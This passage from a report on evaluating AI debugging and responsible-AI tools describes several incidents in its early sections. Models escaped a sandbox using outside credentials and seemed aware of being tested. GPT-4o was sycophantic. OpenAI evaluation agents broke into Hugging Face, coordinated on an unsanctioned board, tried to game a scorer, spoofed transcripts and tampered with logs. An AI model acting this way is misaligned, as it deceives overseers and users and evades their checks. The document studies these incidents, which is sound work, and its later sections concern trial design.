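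Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running software), most of which a model could solve only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%. Anthropic seems to have largely fixed this fault, but some of the improvement could be limited to tests, because Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2.

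Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, and names interpretability research as one of four kinds of evidence it uses. An obvious test of the fix would be to suppress the model's representation of being tested and rerun the sandbox scenarios. If the rate stayed near 3%, the evidence that the fix worked would be much stronger.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

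On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it didn't catch the problem before launch, and describes how it had tested the model. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared this longer one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

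OpenAI had done much of what the guidelines recommend. It ran automated evaluations, which looked good, and gave the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation that could confirm their impression, and it went ahead because the evaluation results and user data were positive.

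Users tend to like flattery, so a test of whether they like a model will favor one that flatters them, and the numbers therefore partly reflected the fault. The training had a similar problem, since the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Google advises developers to choose metrics that match their goal, which would have applied here, but its advice does not include a way to detect when an approval rating has stopped matching that goal.

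Restoring the earlier version was a reliable repair because OpenAI already knew how that version behaved. The repair didn't depend on knowing the cause of the fault. OpenAI had made several changes at once and concluded only that they may have combined to make the model sycophantic. To find the cause, it would have had to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out one change each time. A simple check would probably have been enough to prevent the fault. OpenAI could have taken a few hundred conversations in which the user is plainly wrong and scored whether the model agreed, which would have given the uneasy testers a measurement of the problem. OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy in its tests before release.

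Similarly, the loan developer doesn't need to know which internal features produced a flattering letter if she kept last week's version of the assistant and can go back to it.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from each other. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

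The investigation that followed is a good test of how far investigators can diagnose misbehaviour by reading what agents wrote. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a Redwood Research employee spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the agents' chains of thought and the messages they exchanged on an unsanctioned board. According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood employee's summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents used the board during the period under investigation. There were over 70,000 messages, too many for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used AI systems to help.

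The investigators concluded from the written record that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, so that they could get it to accept solutions that cheated. The actions alone would have left this motive unclear, since an agent that breaks into a website during a test might instead be trying to steal the answers. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore have done little to fix the problem. A developer who knows the motive can examine how training rewarded the agents for satisfying a scorer.

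In a post archived by The Code, one of the investigators wrote that they had mapped out the overall story and understood fairly well, in aggregate, how the agents reasoned about some important topics. These included whether the agents knew their conduct was unwanted and how they thought about deceiving people. The investigator expected such work to get harder. This investigation had relied on readable reasoning and on having no strong reason to think that the AI systems helping with it would sabotage it.

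noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so an investigator who trusted them all would have got part of the story wrong. Comparing an agent's reasoning with its messages to others, and both with server logs, makes false records easier to catch, but the agents had also tried to tamper with logs.

The incident supports the advice to keep chains of thought readable, since an investigation like this would have been nearly impossible without them. It also shows that readable reasoning achieves little if nothing reads it in time. An alarm for any message between supposedly isolated agents would have needed no interpretability, and could have gone off tens of thousands of messages earlier.

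The investigation also did not explain why training had produced agents that behaved like this. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. The investigation reconstructed what the agents did and much of what they were trying to do in six days, but a developer also needs the findings of a full investigation to be sure that a repair has worked.

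### Why successes can't be counted from published cases

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a method can work. The tag experiment shows that heat maps can expose a shortcut, and the suppression experiments show that internal analysis can reveal something ordinary tests miss. These cases don't show how often the methods work, which is what a developer wants to know when deciding whether to spend a week on a tool.

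Published cases can't tell her, because companies choose what to publish. Suppose a tool helps in a share $r$ of investigations, and a company publishes a share $s$ of its successes and a share $f$ of its failures. The share of published cases in which the tool helped is

$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

Suppose the tool helps only one time in ten, and the company writes up half of the successes but one failure in a hundred. About 85% of the published cases will then be successes (0.05/0.059). These numbers are invented, but honest reporting could produce a similar skew, because an engineer who spends a week looking at features and learns nothing rarely has anything to write about.

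Some of the embarrassing cases that companies have published were already public. Millions of people had seen the sycophantic GPT-4o, and Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Faults that only the developer knows about are easier to keep quiet, and a developer that does report them can have decent reasons for leaving out details. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour that the company found, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It omits the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request, and gives less detail about each case than it otherwise would. This protects the organisations, but it means outsiders cannot check the diagnosis.

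Outside authorship makes the METR investigation more independent, but OpenAI set the period it covered and could redact the report. METR says no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

System cards are less selective than single case reports, because Anthropic publishes one with every model whether or not the analysis found anything interesting. A company could go further by logging each investigation when it starts and later adding the tool used, the time spent and the outcome. The lender could do this in a spreadsheet. After 30 faults, its developer would know more about how often SHAP helps her than she could learn from all the success stories the toolkit's makers have published.

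## How the guidance itself is evaluated

The lender's log would show how often SHAP helps one developer at one company. A toolkit's publisher could ask the same question about developers in general, but it first has to decide what counts as helping. Two possible measures are usability, which is how easily the intended users can apply the guidance, and effectiveness, which is whether using it causes the intended change in how people build systems or how those systems behave.

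Suppose the lender's team adopts a debugging toolkit that installs in ten minutes and has clear charts, and everyone on the team rates it 6 out of 7. A year later, the team has shipped as many faulty models as the year before, because most of the faults came from old records that nobody used the toolkit to examine. The toolkit is very usable but ineffective for this team. A tedious checklist that everyone dislikes might be more effective if it prompts somebody to ask where the loans came from and they discover the closed branch.

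### What 37 publications measured

In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) examined which of the two properties researchers test. In late 2022 they compiled a list of 243 tools for responsible AI, removed those that didn't fit their definition, and picked 27 of the remaining 145 for variety. The sample includes InterpretML, the What-If Tool and the Learning Interpretability Tool, but more of the tools concern fairness or documentation. They left out general guidelines that need further work before anyone can apply them, so the results apply better to toolkits and templates than to Google's page of advice.

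They found 37 publications about the 27 tools. One author copied out the passages about evaluation. Two authors labelled these passages and grouped the labels into themes over several rounds, and all three discussed the final set.

Only four of the 37 publications directly discuss effectiveness, and only two of those tried to study it, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. The third asserts that a workshop game has a societal impact because it is effective, and the fourth points out that measurements of users capture only part of what makes a project succeed. Most of the rest deal with usability or just demonstrate the tool. For 13 publications, the only evaluation Berman and colleagues list is a worked example, an illustrative case study or the makers' own experience. Their list of methods doesn't include controlled experiments, which are also rare in the wider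 field. Deng and colleagues found them in two of the 161 practitioner studies they reviewed.

The usual evaluation is a small study in which each participant works through a tutorial alone and then uses the tool on a public dataset, such as the 1994 census records. *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), one of the 37, is fairly typical. It gave 20 practitioners a simulated scenario in which they used fairness toolkits to make important decisions. According to Berman and colleagues, each participant played the decision-maker for a team and reviewed a notebook of analysis supposedly written by a teammate. The toolkits strongly influenced the participants' decisions, which is more than most of these studies show. But a toolkit can influence a decision for the worse, and the participants had no real teammates to disagree with them or insist on a launch date.

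Many of the publications also count it in a tool's favor if it fits developers' existing routines. In one, a goal was for users to be able to try a feature without reading the documentation. Berman and colleagues point out that this is in tension with the assumption behind these tools, that existing routines aren't good enough. If the lender's toolkit made the developer spend half a day examining each district before launch, she would probably rate it poorly for convenience, but the examination might reveal the fault. In the 2024 experiment that compared ready-made explanations with none, the people who had to do more of the work themselves gave more correct answers.

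Berman and colleagues chose their sample for breadth and read only public documents in English. Companies may have run better evaluations and kept them private, but developers choosing a toolkit can't use those.

### What education research can offer

School curricula are similarly hard to evaluate, because they have to work in many different classrooms and pupils may like a new one without learning any more than before. The US Department of Education therefore runs the What Works Clearinghouse, which judges evaluations of teaching methods against common standards and publishes the results. Berman and colleagues suggest that responsible AI could use something similar, since they know of no central repository for evaluations of its tools.

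They also ask evaluators to write down a theory of change, a series of causal statements explaining how using a tool should lead to its goal. Their example is a form for documenting datasets. At the lender, the theory might be that whoever compiles the loan records will note on the form that a badly run branch has closed, that the developer will read the form before training, and that she will then leave out that branch's loans.

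An evaluator can measure each of these steps separately. If the form makes no difference, she can check how many forms mentioned the branch and how many developers opened them, since a form that nobody fills in needs a different remedy from one that nobody reads. Writing out the steps also exposes other explanations for a good result. For example, if she recruits participants through her own contacts, as happened in many of the 37 publications, they may care more about responsible AI than most developers do, and might have asked about the closed branch without the form.

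Critics of learning outcomes in education argue that a test can end up measuring how good pupils are at taking tests. Evaluations of debugging toolkits could have the same problem if they rely on one measure. If every evaluation used a planted postcode fault, toolkit makers would soon design their tools to find that kind of fault. Evaluators would need to vary the faults and keep them secret until the study was over.

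Berman and colleagues suggest that evaluators who can't control for every difference between workplaces could set the more modest goal of finding the conditions under which a tool seems to work, such as having a manager who allows time for it. This wouldn't prove that the tool causes any improvement, but it could help later researchers decide what to measure.

### Whether anyone tested the tools at all

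A year later, in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked a more basic question of a larger set of tools, which was whether their makers mentioned any test of usability or effectiveness. From 1,313 papers, they identified 226 tools that give concrete guidance, and only 82 of these (36.3%) came with any mention of such a test. The paper gives the number without one as 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches the paper's own figure of 63.7%.

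The standard for passing was low, since a hypothetical case study or a test that the code ran was enough. Model cards passed because the paper that introduced them included two hypothetical examples of a completed card. The share of tools with evidence that they improve real systems must therefore be below 36.3%, perhaps well below.

However, Kuehnert and colleagues looked only at each tool's own documentation, so they may have missed later tests by other researchers. They defend this choice by arguing, plausibly, that busy organisations are unlikely to search for outside evidence. They also excluded tools as narrow as a single explanation method, so the figure doesn't cover LIME or SHAP, which researchers have tested extensively. Two of the researchers independently labelled a subset of the tools. The paper reports good agreement between them on which jobs and stages of development a tool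 addresses, but doesn't report how well they agreed on whether a tool had been tested.

Kuehnert and colleagues worry that untested tools provide false assurance. If the lender's developer runs an untested bias checker and it finds nothing, she may stop looking for bias. She would have been better off skipping the checker and reading the loan records.

### Who does the evaluating

Companies made 15 of the 27 tools in the 2024 review, and their own researchers often evaluate these tools. Berman and colleagues identify four publications whose authors recruited participants only from the large technology firm where they worked. The publications cover the What-If Tool, Data Cards, InterpretML and Judgment Call, a game for discussing the ethics of a product.

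Access to practitioners is a good reason for companies to evaluate their own guidance. Outsiders find it hard to recruit practitioners and harder still to watch them work, while a company researcher can email a few hundred colleagues. Academics took part in 87% of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, and researchers with an industry affiliation in only about 20%. Deng and colleagues also report that academics often evaluate their own tools in isolation from the deadlines and other constraints of real development. Even an independent evaluation can therefore reveal little about ordinary work if only outsiders conduct it.

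The drawback is a conflict of interest. A company researcher who finds that her employer's toolkit doesn't work may face pressure to soften the result or leave it unpublished. Her participants may also be reluctant to criticise a colleague's product, and may know the company's software better than other users do. Even an honest researcher can make a favourable result more likely by measuring whether people like a tool instead of whether their models improve.

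The conflict doesn't always lead to flattering results. Researchers at Microsoft helped show that data scientists overlooked obvious problems while using InterpretML. The 2024 review has a similar conflict. Its title page lists two of its three authors at Google Research, and a statement in the paper describes all three as working for an industry research institution. They criticised evaluations of their employer's tools as well as other tools, which makes the criticism more credible. But they hope better evaluations will help persuade people to adopt the tools, so they may be less inclined to ask whether some of them are worth having. One of the three, Madaio, also co-wrote *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, so the two reviews aren't entirely independent.

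Some of the conflict is avoidable. Researchers can register their hypotheses and methods publicly before they collect data, which Berman and colleagues suggest as a model for the field. A company could then supply the participants while outsiders analyse the results, under an agreement that lets them publish whatever they find.

### How many people a trial would need

The most direct test would be to give a toolkit to a random half of a group of developers and ask the whole group to debug the same model, which contains a planted fault. Detecting a smaller improvement would require more developers.

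Suppose 40% of developers find the fault without the toolkit ($p_0$) and 60% find it with the toolkit ($p_1$). Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists (a two-sided 5% test) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Those two choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. The number needed in each group is about

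$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.48}{0.04} \approx 94.1$$

which rounds up to 95. With 20 participants in two groups of ten, the chance of detecting the same improvement would be only about 15%. A small study that finds no benefit is therefore very weak evidence that a toolkit doesn't work.

Teammates also share managers, habits and advice, so if the researchers assign whole teams, five people in one team provide less information than five unconnected people. The required number of people grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the team size and $\rho$ is the correlation between teammates' results. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and each group needs about 133 people, or 27 teams.

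Uptake matters even more. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), large firms gave licences for Microsoft's AI assistant to randomly chosen workers, and on average only 38% of them used it in a given week. If 38% of developers used a debugging toolkit that raised their success rate from 40% to 60%, the rate for the whole group would rise by only 7.6 percentage points.

| Improvement in the share who find the fault | People needed per group |
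|---|---|
| 40% to 60%, assigning individuals | 95 |
| 40% to 60%, assigning teams of five | 133 |
| 40% to 50%, assigning individuals | 385 |
| 40% to 47.6%, because only 38% use the toolkit | About 665 |

The researchers should compare developers by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the toolkit, and report uptake separately. Keen developers are more likely to use the toolkit, so comparing users with everyone else would lose the benefit of random assignment.

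### What a trial should measure

Each developer should examine a sound model as well as a faulty one, because a toolkit could increase the number of faults found just by making people suspicious. Suppose developers with the toolkit report a postcode fault in 60% of the faulty models and 50% of the sound ones, while developers without it report one in 40% and 10%. The toolkit group found more faults, but the other group was far better at distinguishing faulty models from sound ones.

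Developers with the toolkit may also do better only because they spend longer on the task, for example three hours instead of one. Giving both groups the same three hours would test this. Both groups should also be free to use any other tools they normally use. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) measured an AI assistant's effect on accuracy and completion time while letting participants search the web or use other AI tools, so the result reflects what the assistant added to those.

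Finally, the developers should submit a repaired model, and the researchers should test it on new data. For the loan model, they could use loans from after the branch closed, which would show whether the repair merely deleted the postcode column and left the model to use the area code. The researchers should also check how accurate the scores are in other districts.

Researchers can also ask participants in the same trial how useful they found the toolkit. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) gave developers a standard programming task, measured their performance, and asked those who had GitHub Copilot how helpful it was and how much time they thought it had saved them. Similar data on a debugging toolkit would help show whether developers' ratings predict how many faults they find, and so how much to rely on the many existing usability studies.

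### Trials when practice keeps changing

One objection is that AI changes faster than anyone can run a trial. Toolkits get new versions every few weeks, and developers change how they work. By the time a result is published, it may describe a toolkit that no longer exists and models that nobody builds anymore.

Trials can be quick, though. The Copilot experiment ran for about five weeks in 2022. *Dear Diary* (2024) gave some engineers at a large software organisation access to the same tool for three weeks, asked others to avoid such tools, and had everyone fill in a daily diary. Google recruited its own engineers in June and July 2024 for a randomised trial of AI coding tools, according to *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). So Google, one of the main publishers of interpretability guidance, already knows how to run such a trial. These studies tested coding assistants, whose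 benefits to a company are easier to see than those of a debugging guide, but a trial of guidance would use much the same method.

Researchers can also test advice that will outlast a particular version of the software. "Examine each district separately" could remain good advice after the current toolkit is obsolete, unlike a result about the colours in this year's dashboard. Short trials still can't show whether a team ships fewer faults over a year, and results for loan models may not apply to language models.

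### Trials when organisations decide

A more serious objection to testing individual developers is that guidance works through organisations. A developer who finds the postcode fault counts as a success in the trial, but at work she would still have to convince her manager to delay the launch. Guidance could help her do that, for instance by giving her a document from Google to show the manager, and a trial of individuals would miss this benefit.

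Assigning whole teams partly addresses this, because the manager is then part of the trial too. Researchers can check whether the fault reached customers as well as whether anyone noticed it. If companies don't want to withhold a promising toolkit from half their teams, they can introduce it in stages, in random order. With 54 teams, nine could receive it each month for six months, so in the third month 27 would have it and 27 would still be waiting.

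Staggered introduction also helps when practice keeps changing. If a better coding assistant arrives in the third month, teams with and without the toolkit both get it, so comparing them within that month avoids mistaking the assistant's effect for the toolkit's. A simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the two. But the design needs its own sample-size calculation because it measures the same teams repeatedly. Waiting teams may also borrow the toolkit from colleagues who already have it, which would make it look less effective than it is.

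Each month, the researchers could plant a new fault in a test copy of each team's model so that they have something to measure, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. The fault would never reach customers, and each team would handle it with its usual people and deadlines.

The M365 Copilot study shows that companies will accept random allocation when a resource is scarce. Most of the participating firms kept to it for the full six months, but most also excluded the workers they considered the highest priority, so the results may not apply to those workers. Published advice is harder to ration than licences, because anyone can read Google's page. A company could instead randomise who gets training on the page, or a paid afternoon to work through it, and measure the effect of that support.

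If a company won't randomise anything, researchers can compare groups that happened to have different access to a tool. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) used the fact that the early version of GitHub Copilot officially supported some programming languages, such as Python and Go, but not others, such as Java and C++. An interpretability toolkit that at first worked with only some kinds of model would allow a similar comparison. Suppose faults per project fell from 10 to 7 among teams with supported models, and from 9 to 8 among the rest. The first group's fall of three, minus the second group's fall of one, gives an estimated effect of two fewer faults per project. This estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, which researchers could partly check by comparing the groups' fault rates in earlier years.
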